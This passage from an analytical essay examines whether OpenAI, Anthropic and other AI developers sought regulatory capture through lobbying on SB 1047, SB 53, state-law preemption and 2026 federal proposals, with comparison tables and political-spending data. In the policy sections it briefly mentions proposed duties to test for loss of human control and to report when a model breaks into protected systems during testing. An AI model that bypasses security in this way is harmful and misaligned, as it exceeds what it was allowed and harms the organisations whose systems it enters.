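The Center for American Progress (2025) argued that the largest technology companies wanted "a more permissive legal environment" as well as clarity. If so, preemption would be what Carpenter and Moss called corrosive capture. It would also be an efficient way to weaken rules, because a company that persuades Congress once no longer has to persuade fifty state legislatures.

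The charge of regulatory capture is plausible when companies ask Congress to bar state AI laws without replacing them. When they ask for a federal replacement, the charge's plausibility depends on what the federal rule requires, since a strong federal law that overrode a weak state one would protect the public better. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, companies that asked for preemption and failed to get it did not achieve regulatory capture.

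### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, House Republicans added a provision to President Trump's budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. O'Donoghue (2025) warned that it would end state experiments that might lead to better policy. The Carnegie Endowment concluded that universal preemption was probably unnecessary for now, and pointed out that the provision would have blocked these laws "without supplying a federal replacement".

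The moratorium was much broader than OpenAI's proposal. It covered state laws on deepfakes, hiring and consumer protection as well as frontier safety, and companies had to do nothing in exchange. Because budget bills can contain only measures that affect federal finances, Senator Ted Cruz tied the moratorium to federal money for broadband. He later said the condition applied only to $500 million in new funds, but Bellan and Zeff reported that his wording also put at risk money the government had already promised to states.

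Reporters generally counted OpenAI as a supporter of the moratorium. Bellan and Zeff listed Altman among those in favor, The Verge's *The war is on for Congress’ AI law ban* described the company as having "lobbied publicly for a moratorium on state laws", and Tech Policy Press wrote more cautiously that Altman "apparently" supported the provisions. The remarks they quoted are less definite. Altman had told Cruz at a hearing that he could hardly imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation". In late June he told the podcast *Hard Fork* that a patchwork would "probably be a real mess", but that he would welcome some adaptive regulation of AI's greatest existential risks. Lehane wrote on LinkedIn that the patchwork "isn't working". Neither man mentioned the moratorium in these remarks, which are all compatible with wanting a federal law to replace the state ones.

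Still, both men spoke publicly in the week before the vote, when anyone would have taken their remarks as support for the moratorium. A company that wanted a federal replacement could easily have said that it opposed a moratorium without one. The silence is modest evidence against the sincere reading, though perhaps weaker evidence than the March submission, because OpenAI wrote that itself.

Republicans split over the moratorium. Senator Josh Hawley objected on states' rights grounds, and Senator Marsha Blackburn, who led the effort to remove it, said it could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike it from the bill. The Center for American Progress warned against reading the vote as near-unanimous opposition to preemption, since many senators had objected to how Cruz fitted the moratorium to the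 budget rules. Cruz promised to try again.

### The executive order and the legislative framework

The lobbying continued after the vote. In August, Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) reported that OpenAI, Meta and Google were pressing the White House and Congress to block state regulation. According to TechTarget, Google had asked for preemption of state rules on frontier AI in its own March submission. In the autumn, House members looked for a way to attach preemption to the annual defense bill, and TechCrunch's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown* described an industry pushing for "a national standard or none at all".

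Trump declared in November that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", and in December he signed an executive order that aimed for a "minimally burdensome" one. The order set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal funds, but it did not contain the standard itself. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), the Justice Department was the only agency to carry out its instructions by the March 11, 2026 deadline. The Next Web (2026) noted that the order did not invalidate any state laws, so companies still had to comply with all of them. As OpenAI had said in its footnote, only Congress could grant the preemption it wanted.

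The administration sent Congress its legislative framework on March 20, 2026. According to Goodwin's *Trump Administration Unveils Its AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), the framework would let states enforce general laws, decide where data centers go and govern their own use of AI. States could not regulate AI development or penalize developers for crimes others commit with their models. The administration promised a single national standard but urged Congress not to create "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". The framework left out national security, cybersecurity and high-risk AI, apart from a request that security agencies build up their technical expertise.

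On frontier safety, the framework would take away states' power to make developers test their models or publish safety plans, without giving that power to any federal agency. This went further than OpenAI's request a year earlier, which would have exempted companies from state laws only if they shared their models. It was also the opposite of Altman's 2023 proposal for a new licensing agency.

The framework resembles what OpenAI asked for in March 2025, but this does not establish that the company endorsed it. Goodwin's analysis records no response from OpenAI. When Lehane reviewed state and federal action on AI safety in July 2026, he mentioned neither the framework nor the December order, though he praised the administration's separate work on testing models.

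### The bills since March 2026

Two days before the White House released its framework, Blackburn published a 291-page draft bill that would replace state laws with much heavier federal regulation. It would impose a duty of care on developers of high-risk systems and let federal officials, state attorneys general and private citizens sue AI developers. It would also override state laws on catastrophic risks from frontier models. A company that only wanted a single national rule could accept such a bill, but one that wanted light regulation would oppose it. OpenAI's position on the draft would therefore be unusually good evidence of its motives, but Lehane's July review does not mention the draft either.

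In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) called many provisions in proposals by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, "thoughtful and worthy of support". This is OpenAI's most specific endorsement of federal legislation in this dispute, though Lehane did not say which provisions he meant. He also said a national law should require the most capable developers to have independent audits, incident reports, strong security and protection for whistleblowers, all of which SB 1047 had contained. He wanted federal experts to lead the testing of advanced models, and he preferred preventing harm to relying mainly on "accountability afterward", which suggests that OpenAI still disliked liability.

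OpenAI had moved from seeking a bar on state AI laws with almost no federal replacement to seeking a federal standard with real duties. Lehane wrote that federal and state efforts should "reinforce one another", and he praised states for passing similar laws, an approach OpenAI called "reverse federalism". He did not expressly ask Congress to override state laws, but he wanted a single national regime and warned states not to take on national security risks or highly technical reviews.

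The timing makes it hard to fully believe that OpenAI was simply specifying, at last, the federal rules it had wanted since 2023. By July 2026 California and New York had enacted frontier safety laws, the Illinois legislature had approved one, and the federal government had begun to hold back individual models. Preemption without federal rules to replace the state laws had failed in the Senate and, as Fortune reported in August, was losing favor with voters. Like the carmakers in the 1960s, OpenAI offered Congress binding duties only after it had become unlikely to escape state laws without them.

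The White House was still looking for ways to block some state laws that summer. In September, OpenAI backed four California bills while asking Congress for mandatory rules, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*.

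## How rival companies' positions differed

OpenAI's conduct is easier to interpret alongside that of the five other large developers that faced the same bills. If leading developers wanted regulation because it keeps entrants out, those in similar market positions should have wanted similar rules, but they did not. Anthropic, whose business most resembles OpenAI's, took nearly the opposite position on SB 1047 on the same day. Anthropic later opposed the federal moratorium on state AI laws, while OpenAI appeared to favor it.

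### Positions on four measures

Most of the large companies objected to SB 1047. Transformer reported that an Assembly committee's analysis listed Google as opposed unless amended and Meta as having "concerns". Meta told lawmakers the bill would "deter AI innovation in California", and Google wrote that it would make the state "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to Local News Matters. Microsoft also sent lawmakers a long letter, and The Markup treated all three companies as opponents. Elon Musk, who ran xAI, endorsed the bill.

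Anthropic's position on SB 1047 changed over the summer of 2024. In a July 23 letter, Anthropic (2024) offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. After they adopted some of the company's proposed changes, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Newsom on August 21 that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs.

The next year, Anthropic (2025) endorsed California's lighter SB 53. Meta called the bill a step in the right direction, but only after the legislature had passed it. OpenAI's Chris Lehane wrote to Newsom in August 2025 urging him not to adopt rules that might drive startups away, though AI News noted that he did not mention SB 53 by name.

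Anthropic was nearly alone in its position on preemption. *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025) confirmed that the company had opposed the moratorium. Google was still lobbying Congress to override state laws in 2026. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reported that Google executives and lobbyists were among those who met a dozen congressional aides on an industry-funded trip to Austin.

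Companies also lobby through trade groups, whose positions are not necessarily those of every member. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents Amazon, Google and Meta, asked Newsom to veto SB 1047 (CCIA, 2024). A coalition made the same request in Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the bill's requirements premature in its *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024). CCIA was still campaigning for a single federal rulebook in late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

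In the table, a dash means that the company has no known position of its own.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Preemption of state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed; its letter, August 2024 | Warned against new state rules without naming the bill; AI News, August 2025 | Praised similar state laws; Lehane, July 2026 | Asked for it; Lehane, March 2025 |
| Anthropic | Support if amended, then benefits "likely outweigh" costs; Anthropic, July 2024, and Anthropic, August 2024 | Endorsed; Anthropic, September 2025 | Its policy chief, Jack Clark, criticized the bill; his public remarks, 2025 | Opposed the moratorium, prefers a federal standard; Amodei, October 2025 |
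| Google | Opposed unless amended; Transformer, mid-2024 | — | — | Asked for it on frontier AI; TechTarget, March 2025 |
| Microsoft | Critical letter to lawmakers; The Markup, August 2024 | — | — | Lobbyists acting for it backed the moratorium; press reports, 2025 |
| Meta | "Concerns"; Transformer, mid-2024 | Favorable after passage; company statement, September 2025 | — | Lobbied for it; Bloomberg Government, August 2025 |
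| xAI | Musk endorsed it; his public statement, August 2024 | — | — | — |
| Trade groups (not company positions) | Opposed; CCIA, Chamber of Progress and U.S. Chamber of Commerce, August and September 2024 | — | CCIA, Tech:NYC and the AI Alliance opposed it; their statements, 2025 | CCIA wants one federal rulebook; Broadband Breakfast, November 2026 |

A company marked with a dash was not necessarily neutral. Transformer found that every major AI company, including Anthropic, either lobbied against SB 1047 directly or belonged to a group that did. Microsoft, Google and Meta all belong to Tech:NYC, so each could let the group oppose the RAISE Act and avoid bad publicity.

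### What Anthropic asked for in SB 1047

Hank Dempsey, who handled Anthropic's state and local policy, wrote in the July letter that SB 1047 had a worthwhile "safety core", the idea that developers should have a safety plan, tell the public honestly how it works, and have some incentive to make it effective. He objected mainly to enforcement before any harm had happened. The state could have sued a developer for large penalties because officials thought its precautions inadequate, at a time when nobody knew which precautions worked. Anthropic's leaders had spent months on the company's own plan and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch.

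Anthropic wanted the law to rely on deterrence instead. A developer that spent more than $100 million on a model would have to publish a safety plan, but the state would not decide what went into it. Officials could act before a catastrophe only if the developer failed to produce or follow a plan, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of one. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Dempsey accepted that no court should blame a laptop manufacturer for a terrorist attack planned on a laptop, because the manufacturer cannot prevent it, but he argued that an AI developer can train its model to refuse to help.

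| What Anthropic asked for | What happened |
|---|---|
| Penalties before harm only for dishonesty, a missing or ignored plan, or imminent catastrophic risk | Mostly granted, but the attorney general could still seek court orders before any harm |
| No Frontier Model Division | Granted, though some of its powers moved to another agency |
| Courts to consider the quality of a safety plan when they assess liability | Granted |
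| No penalty of perjury | Granted |
| Fine-tuners covered only above $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | Granted in part, with a $10 million minimum |
| 15 days to report a safety incident | Refused; the limit stayed at 72 hours |
| Narrower protection for whistleblowers | Refused |
| No duty on cloud companies to check their customers' identities | Refused |

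Amodei told Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and Anthropic's version. He thought companies like his could manage the burden, but he was "not certain" the bill was worth having and did not ask the governor to sign it. One of his remaining worries was that requiring auditors to judge whether a developer had taken "reasonable care" might distract them from the core safety questions.

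Amodei accepted much of OpenAI's main argument against the bill, agreeing that the federal government might in theory be best placed to handle national security risks. But he doubted that Congress would act in time, and he thought California could draw on federal expertise by using the AI Safety Institute's guidance. A preference for federal law alone therefore does not explain opposition to the bill.

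Most of Anthropic's proposed amendments would have eased SB 1047's requirements for Anthropic itself, which is what a company trying to shape regulation would want. They are harder to explain as an attempt to keep out startups. Anthropic asked that officials be able to raise the coverage threshold so that the bill covered fewer models, whereas a company seeking protection from small competitors would want a lower threshold. It also wanted the fine-tuning rule to apply only to "larger, better resourced companies". However, its request to delete a section on uniform pricing for computing and AI models is more consistent with keeping out startups, because the section might have helped small buyers who cannot negotiate discounts.

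### SB 53 and the moratorium

SB 53 gave Anthropic much of what it had failed to get in 2024, including 15 days to report safety incidents. The company praised the bill for requiring disclosure rather than imposing the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047. Amodei told KQED that precise tests would have been too rigid and quickly outdated.

Anthropic also had a competitive reason to support the bill. SB 53 would make every large developer do what Anthropic already did, so none could gain an advantage by cutting back its safety work. A former congressional staffer had described this strategy to Wei and colleagues as a modest way for a company to use regulation against competitors. But the competitors in this case were other large companies, because the bill exempted any company with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Amodei said Anthropic had proposed an early version of that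 exemption.

If complying with such a law cost $5 million a year, a company just above the threshold would pay 1 percent of its revenue, while Anthropic, whose annualized revenue was $7 billion in October 2025, would pay about 0.07 percent. The smaller of the large developers would bear a relatively heavier burden, but 1 percent of revenue would hardly drive one out of business, and a startup below the threshold would pay nothing.

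In its endorsement, Anthropic also asked for developers to describe their tests in greater detail and for regulators to be able to update the rules, and it warned that the computing threshold might miss some powerful models. A company that sincerely wanted regulation would treat a transparency law as a first step in this way. The warning about the threshold would also suit a company that wanted the law to cover more of its competitors, though the revenue exemption would still have protected the small ones.

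Anthropic's opposition to the moratorium is stronger evidence of its motives, because it risked the company's relationship with an important customer, the Trump administration. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reported that Amodei, in a New York Times essay on June 5, 2025, urged Congress to write transparency rules for AI companies instead of passing the moratorium. In July the Defense Department gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Amodei later wrote that the company preferred a uniform federal approach, but that the moratorium "would have blocked any action without offering a federal alternative".

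### The capture charge against Anthropic

On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the White House's "AI czar", accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, found the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

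Amodei replied a week later. He pointed to the $500 million exemption in SB 53, which is a good answer to the claim that the law would crush startups. He also wrote that tens of thousands of startups were Anthropic's customers, so damaging them "makes no sense for us". This is less convincing, because startups that train competing models or use free open-weight ones are not customers, and rules that hurt only those startups could increase Anthropic's sales.

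Sacks's claim about the "regulatory frenzy" was also too strong. Most of the hundreds of state AI bills in 2025 did not address frontier safety, and Anthropic's policy chief had criticized one of the few that did, the RAISE Act.

Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, arguing that Anthropic wanted rules that only it could easily follow. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports Amodei's reply that his company tried to make proposals that slowed frontier developers while "*advantaging* smaller competitors". He favored rules that would "leave room for open-weights models" but address their particular risks. The real dispute is whether such rules can exist. Anthropic keeps its weights private, so it would bear none of the burden that Ball expected open-weight developers to face.

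Kahn sided mostly with Amodei. He wrote that large restaurant chains probably find it easier than small restaurants to comply with food safety rules, but that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants and the public is better off with the rules. Moss and Carpenter would call this weak capture at most. The comparison is rather generous to Anthropic, because opening a restaurant takes far less capital than training a frontier model, and a small added barrier matters more in a market with few competitors.

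### Startups and their investors

Startups and their investors opposed SB 1047, as would be expected if such rules protect large AI companies from competition. Y Combinator and more than 130 founders warned that the bill's "vague language" could "kill California tech". Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Senator Wiener that his bill would put "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles" in the way of a competitive industry.

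This opposition is evidence that startups expected to lose from the bill, but not that large companies expected to gain. Founders may have misjudged whom the bill covered, or worried that Meta would stop releasing the open models they used. The investors are even harder to classify because of their stakes in OpenAI. A law that protected OpenAI at the expense of startups would have helped one part of their portfolios and hurt another.

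CCIA, a trade group that represents Google and Meta, asked Newsom to veto SB 1047 and made the startups' case against it, telling him that the bill would hurt startups, small businesses and academics, "as opposed to the interests of Big Tech". If Google and Meta had wanted protection from startups and believed the bill would provide it, they would have had little reason to let their trade group ask for a veto. The coalition that wrote to Newsom in August also included Engine, which represents startups, so groups representing both large companies and startups were asking for the same veto.

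### Political spending

From 2025 the companies' leaders and investors also tried to influence who would write the laws. They did this mainly through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with a planned budget of $100 million (Fortune, 2025). It supports light regulation and a single national law that overrides state rules.

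Its principal backers were Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million together, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). OpenAI said Brockman was acting in a personal capacity, according to *AI巨头豪掷数千万美元布局美国选举* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 金融界. Brockman wrote that supporting AI does not mean opposing regulation.

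Anthropic funded the other side. It gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a nonprofit that wants stronger safeguards, and promised another $20 million in July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic barred the group from spending Anthropic's money on elections. That restriction may matter little, because a group that receives money for advocacy can spend more of its other funds on campaigns. Amodei gave $1 million of his own to an affiliated super PAC, according to *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Meta financed its own committees, including two with a combined $65 million that had been dormant when *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* listed them.

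| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Whose decision | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Leading the Future | $50 million | Personal | Gage |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million | Personal | Gage |
| Anthropic | Public First Action | $40 million | Company, not for elections | Reuters |
| Dario Amodei | Public First's super PAC | $1 million | Personal | Baeza Garcia |
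| Meta | Its own two largest committees | $65 million | Company | *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* |

The networks' totals are less certain. Leading the Future told NOTUS that its committees and nonprofits had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but Bloomberg's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) found only $50.8 million in the network's federal filings. Some of the difference may be money given to Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit that, as Citation Needed noted, does not have to name its donors. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) put donations to all such groups from AI developers and a few rich individuals at more than $180 million.

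The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary for a New York House seat in June 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the spending against Bores did not result in the nomination of a clear opponent of regulation.

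In November, Leading the Future lost all three competitive races it entered, including a Senate race in South Carolina where it spent $4.8 million. Its wins came mostly in safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains how such wins make a committee's record look better than it is. The cryptocurrency network Fairshake, on which Leading the Future modeled itself, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite and only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

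The Democrats Public First backed won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 and is going to Congress. Most of the Republicans it backed lost. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, so it is hard to tell how much the money mattered. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, also thought AI's effect on the congressional results was unclear. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

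Brockman's donations are hard to reconcile with the idea that OpenAI's leaders wanted strict rules to keep out startups, though he may have been acting on his own political views rather than the company's. Andreessen had warned in 2023 of a government-backed cartel of AI companies, presumably with OpenAI in mind. By 2025, he and Brockman, OpenAI's president, were funding the same campaign against regulation. A shared interest in weaker rules explains their alliance better than a desire to keep out competitors does. Andreessen Horowitz's stake in OpenAI may also have contributed.

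### How similar the companies are

OpenAI and Anthropic offer the strongest comparison. Both mainly sell access to models whose weights they keep private, and by September 2026 investors valued each at close to $1 trillion. Yet they disagreed on SB 1047 and the moratorium, although market incentives alone should have pushed them toward the same position.

Differences among the other companies could explain their positions without any reference to new entrants. Meta had built its strategy on open weights, so it had more to fear from SB 1047's duties over modified copies of a model. In July 2026, Meta, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia joined more than 20 technology companies in urging the government not to restrict open-weight models broadly (Miller, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*). Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, open or closed.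 If SB 1047 favored the leading companies, xAI, a newcomer in 2024, should have feared it, yet Musk supported the bill. He had warned about AI for years, but he was also fighting OpenAI in court and may not have minded a bill that OpenAI opposed.

OpenAI and Anthropic also differed from each other. ChatGPT had far more users than Anthropic's products, so OpenAI probably had more exposure to lawsuits. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly over safety, and they hired people who shared their concerns. But staff do not always agree with their leaders. Gage lists OpenAI employees among the donors to Dream NYC, a committee allied with Public First, while OpenAI's president was financing the other side.

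The table also contains much less independent evidence than its size suggests. Many cells are empty, several companies worked through the same lobbyists, and a company that asks for preemption is likely to dislike most state bills. The companies' positions also moved closer together as the political climate changed. By November 2026, *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) could describe "urgent" calls for regulation from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and objections from smaller competitors such as Cohere. The moat reading predicts agreement among the leaders, but a shared fear of unpredictable government action would also produce it.

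The comparison helps most in judging OpenAI's decision to oppose SB 1047. Anthropic was a much smaller company in August 2024, but it would have had the same duties under the bill and also preferred federal law, and it still thought the bill workable. OpenAI's market position therefore did not force it to oppose the bill. It may have done so because it was more exposed to lawsuits, or because it thought the danger was lower than Anthropic did. A wish to keep out startups cannot explain why the two companies differed, because both would have had the same reason for it.

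## Support for mandatory rules limited to the largest developers

In September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress to require the largest AI developers to undergo audits, report incidents and publish safety plans. SB 1047 would have made all three compulsory in California. As late as August 2025, OpenAI was asking California to accept commitments made elsewhere in place of the state's own rules.

### The 2025 letter and SB 53

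On August 11, 2025, Lehane (2025) asked Governor Newsom, in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, to treat a frontier developer as compliant with California's requirements if it had signed a comparable framework, such as the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, or entered into a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had announced a week earlier that it would sign the European code. It had also agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, evaluate its models.

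OpenAI would therefore have complied with California's law before the legislature finished writing it. The federal agreement was voluntary, a company that signs the European code might not follow it, and California could not have enforced either. Lehane argued that a state cannot match federal testing, which draws on sensitive information and national security expertise. That is probably true, but companies don't need that expertise to publish a safety plan or report an incident.

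Lehane did not name SB 53, which Newsom signed seven weeks later, on September 29 (O'Melveny, *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation*, 2025).

A year after that letter, Lehane wrote that OpenAI "has supported California's SB 53". OpenAI supported the law by June 2026 at the latest, but not while it was still a bill. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, reported that the company lobbied against the bill in 2025, and Lehane's proposal to Newsom would have let OpenAI satisfy the state without doing anything new. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed.

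On June 3, 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a policy agenda that supported California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as common frameworks for the states. The RAISE Act had probably changed substantially by then. In December 2025, Transformer's *We're in the dumbest timeline* reported that Governor Kathy Hochul was proposing to replace its text with language copied from SB 53. If she largely succeeded, OpenAI's support for the New York law added little to its support for California's.

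SB 315 is better evidence that OpenAI had changed its position. The company endorsed the bill before it became law, and the bill went further than SB 53 by requiring independent verification of key disclosures. By October, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counted Illinois among three states with frontier AI laws. SB 315 is a fairly mild counterexample to the critic jeanne-s's complaint that OpenAI's preference for better regulation was "unfalsifiable" because the right proposal was "always somewhere else".

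### Reverse federalism

OpenAI calls its approach to the states "reverse federalism". States first pass very similar laws that together work as a national standard. Congress then copies that standard into federal law and, under OpenAI's plan, overrides state laws on the same risks. In March 2025 the company had wanted relief from state laws in return for joining a voluntary program. It now accepted that binding federal rules should come before any such relief, which is much closer to what a sincere supporter of regulation would ask for.

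The approach also limits what states should do in the meantime. In July 2026 Lehane listed the essential elements as a published safety framework with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He warned that without discipline in keeping to these elements the country risked "policy creep", and he criticized a "performative or virtue signaling approach". On this view, other states should follow the three state laws but not go beyond them.

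Five weeks later OpenAI itself asked California to go further. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that the company wanted SB 53 to require developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for incidents such as breaking into computer systems. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. In September Lehane said that harmonizing state laws "does not mean freezing requirements in place".

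OpenAI's August request counts against the view that it supported a transparency law only to block stricter ones, because a company with that aim would have stopped at the July position. But OpenAI had already begun to build the safeguards it was asking the state to require.

### The June 2026 blueprint

When OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, it told Senator Wiener in *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) that it had "been clear about our support for federal regulation". It did not set out in detail what a federal law should require until almost two years later, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint dated June 2, 2026, the day President Trump signed his executive order on advanced models.

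At a minimum, OpenAI wanted developers to test their models for severe risks, including help with cyberattacks and with biological or nuclear weapons. It also wanted them to test for loss of human control and for progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build increasingly capable successors. Developers would publish their safety frameworks, secure unreleased model weights, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers. Large developers would hire an independent auditor every year.

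The most ambitious proposal was to require developers to submit the most capable models to CAISI for federal evaluation before release. CAISI would test each model and its safeguards, and the developer would publish the findings and explain how it had responded. But CAISI's job would be "to conduct evaluations and recommend mitigations—not to approve or block deployments". If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

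The duty would start only once CAISI had "sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity". OpenAI proposed ways to build these, including permanent legal status, more money, faster hiring and access to classified computers, but it gave no date. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's blueprint of the same title, concluded that the apparent list of obligations was "really a sequence with unstated prerequisites". Building the agency first is sensible, but it also means that Congress could pass the whole plan and never bring its main requirement into effect because it underfunded CAISI.

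Some people who had worried about OpenAI's lobbying were pleased. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, called the blueprint "highly reasonable" and a serious starting point, but feared that states would give up their powers in exchange for federal rules that nobody enforced. Thezvi also feared that Congress might weaken state laws that were already compromises and then never return to the subject. Nathan Calvin, who in 2025 had wanted to keep state laws as leverage, was wary for much the same reason.

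Dean Ball also thought the blueprint was reasonable. In a comment that thezvi quoted, he argued that having a civilian agency do the testing, mostly without classified methods, would keep evaluation from turning into a licensing system. Ball was about to join OpenAI, but his reason is still informative because Altman had proposed a licensing agency in 2023.

### The September 2026 call

On September 9, Lehane asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" and urged it to act before adjourning. He referred readers to the June blueprint for details and proposed two more requirements. Developers would have to watch for misaligned behavior, in which a model pursues a goal in ways its developers did not intend. They would also have to notify any organization whose security a model bypasses during development or testing, if the model then materially accesses, alters or destroys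 protected systems or information.

He also endorsed four California bills. SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organizations qualified to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would regulate AI auditors. AB 1864 would require companies that synthesize DNA to screen their orders, so that an AI-assisted attacker could not easily buy the materials to make a pathogen. SB 1119 would protect children who use companion chatbots. OpenAI had already supported that bill in a letter to Newsom dated August 28, *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026).

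Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of these bills and had reconsidered "in light of the recent jump in capabilities". He did not say which bills. All four had already passed the legislature, and The Next Web reported that Newsom signed two of them that week. A company gives up little by endorsing bills that late, so the endorsements are at least as consistent with opportunism as with sincerity.

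Lehane's explanation also fits some of the bills better than others. More capable models are a good reason to screen DNA orders and to want competent outside assessors, but a much weaker reason to reconsider protecting children from chatbots. This mismatch may not matter, since OpenAI could have been reconsidering only the other bills.

On September 14 Altman also welcomed a federal framework with consistent requirements but wrote that OpenAI would not wait for one (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*). OpenAI had voluntarily begun to write safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough, before training runs that the company expected to increase capabilities significantly. Such measures can persuade Congress that a law is practical or that it is unnecessary. Lehane had written that industry standards should complement binding rules, not replace them.

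### How the requests compare with SB 1047

The table compares the final text of SB 1047 with OpenAI's requests in the June blueprint and the September call.

| Subject | SB 1047 (2024) | OpenAI's 2026 requests | Stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Written before training, with a redacted version published | Published framework and transparency reports, with redactions | About equal |
| Testing before release | By the developer | By the developer, and by CAISI once it has the capacity | 2026 requests |
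| Audits | Independent and annual | Independent and annual, plus periodic technical assessments by certified organizations | 2026 requests |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | No deadline in the blueprint; "prompt" notice to organizations that a model breaks into | Mixed |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected | About equal |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down every copy it controls | Not among the minimum requirements | SB 1047 |
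| Liability | Attorney general can seek damages, including punitive damages | "Accountability for severe harms" and no "blanket safe harbors", but no new ground for lawsuits | SB 1047 |
| Penalties | Up to 10 percent of the cost of training computation, then up to 30 percent | "Enforceable consequences", with no amounts | SB 1047 |
| Dangerous models | Illegal to release if the risk is unreasonable; courts can intervene | Developer decides after CAISI makes recommendations | SB 1047 |

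OpenAI was asking for most of the precautions it had opposed in SB 1047 in 2024, and it went further than the bill on testing and audits. jeanne-s compared the bill with an earlier OpenAI policy plan and concluded that the company was asking governments for things it had "killed" in California. That overstates OpenAI's role in Newsom's veto, which rested mainly on other arguments, but the proposals do overlap. The overlap also weakens OpenAI's 2024 claim that such rules would drive engineers out of California, unless the harm came entirely from having a state adopt them.

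OpenAI did not ask for SB 1047's enforcement powers. thezvi argued that fines of a million dollars would be far too small for companies of this size, and that even a billion might not be enough without a power to compel compliance. SB 1047 provided that power by letting the attorney general seek a court order.

On liability, the blueprint was still an improvement on OpenAI's other recent conduct. Earlier in 2026, the company had supported SB 3444, a state bill to protect AI developers from liability for critical harms. The blueprint rejects "blanket safe harbors", which is hard to reconcile with that support, though a company can oppose blanket protection and still want partial protection. The Institute for Security and Technology treated liability as a principle that OpenAI had left undeveloped. Lovely's explanation of the fight over SB 1047, that companies fear lawsuits more than safety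 duties, therefore still holds quite well after OpenAI's change of position.

### Whether OpenAI accepted a government veto

None of the 2026 requests would let the government block a release. Altman lobbied against such a power in June, and the blueprint expressly ruled it out. The Institute for Security and Technology contrasted this with another proposed framework, under which the government could block or reverse releases that failed evaluation.

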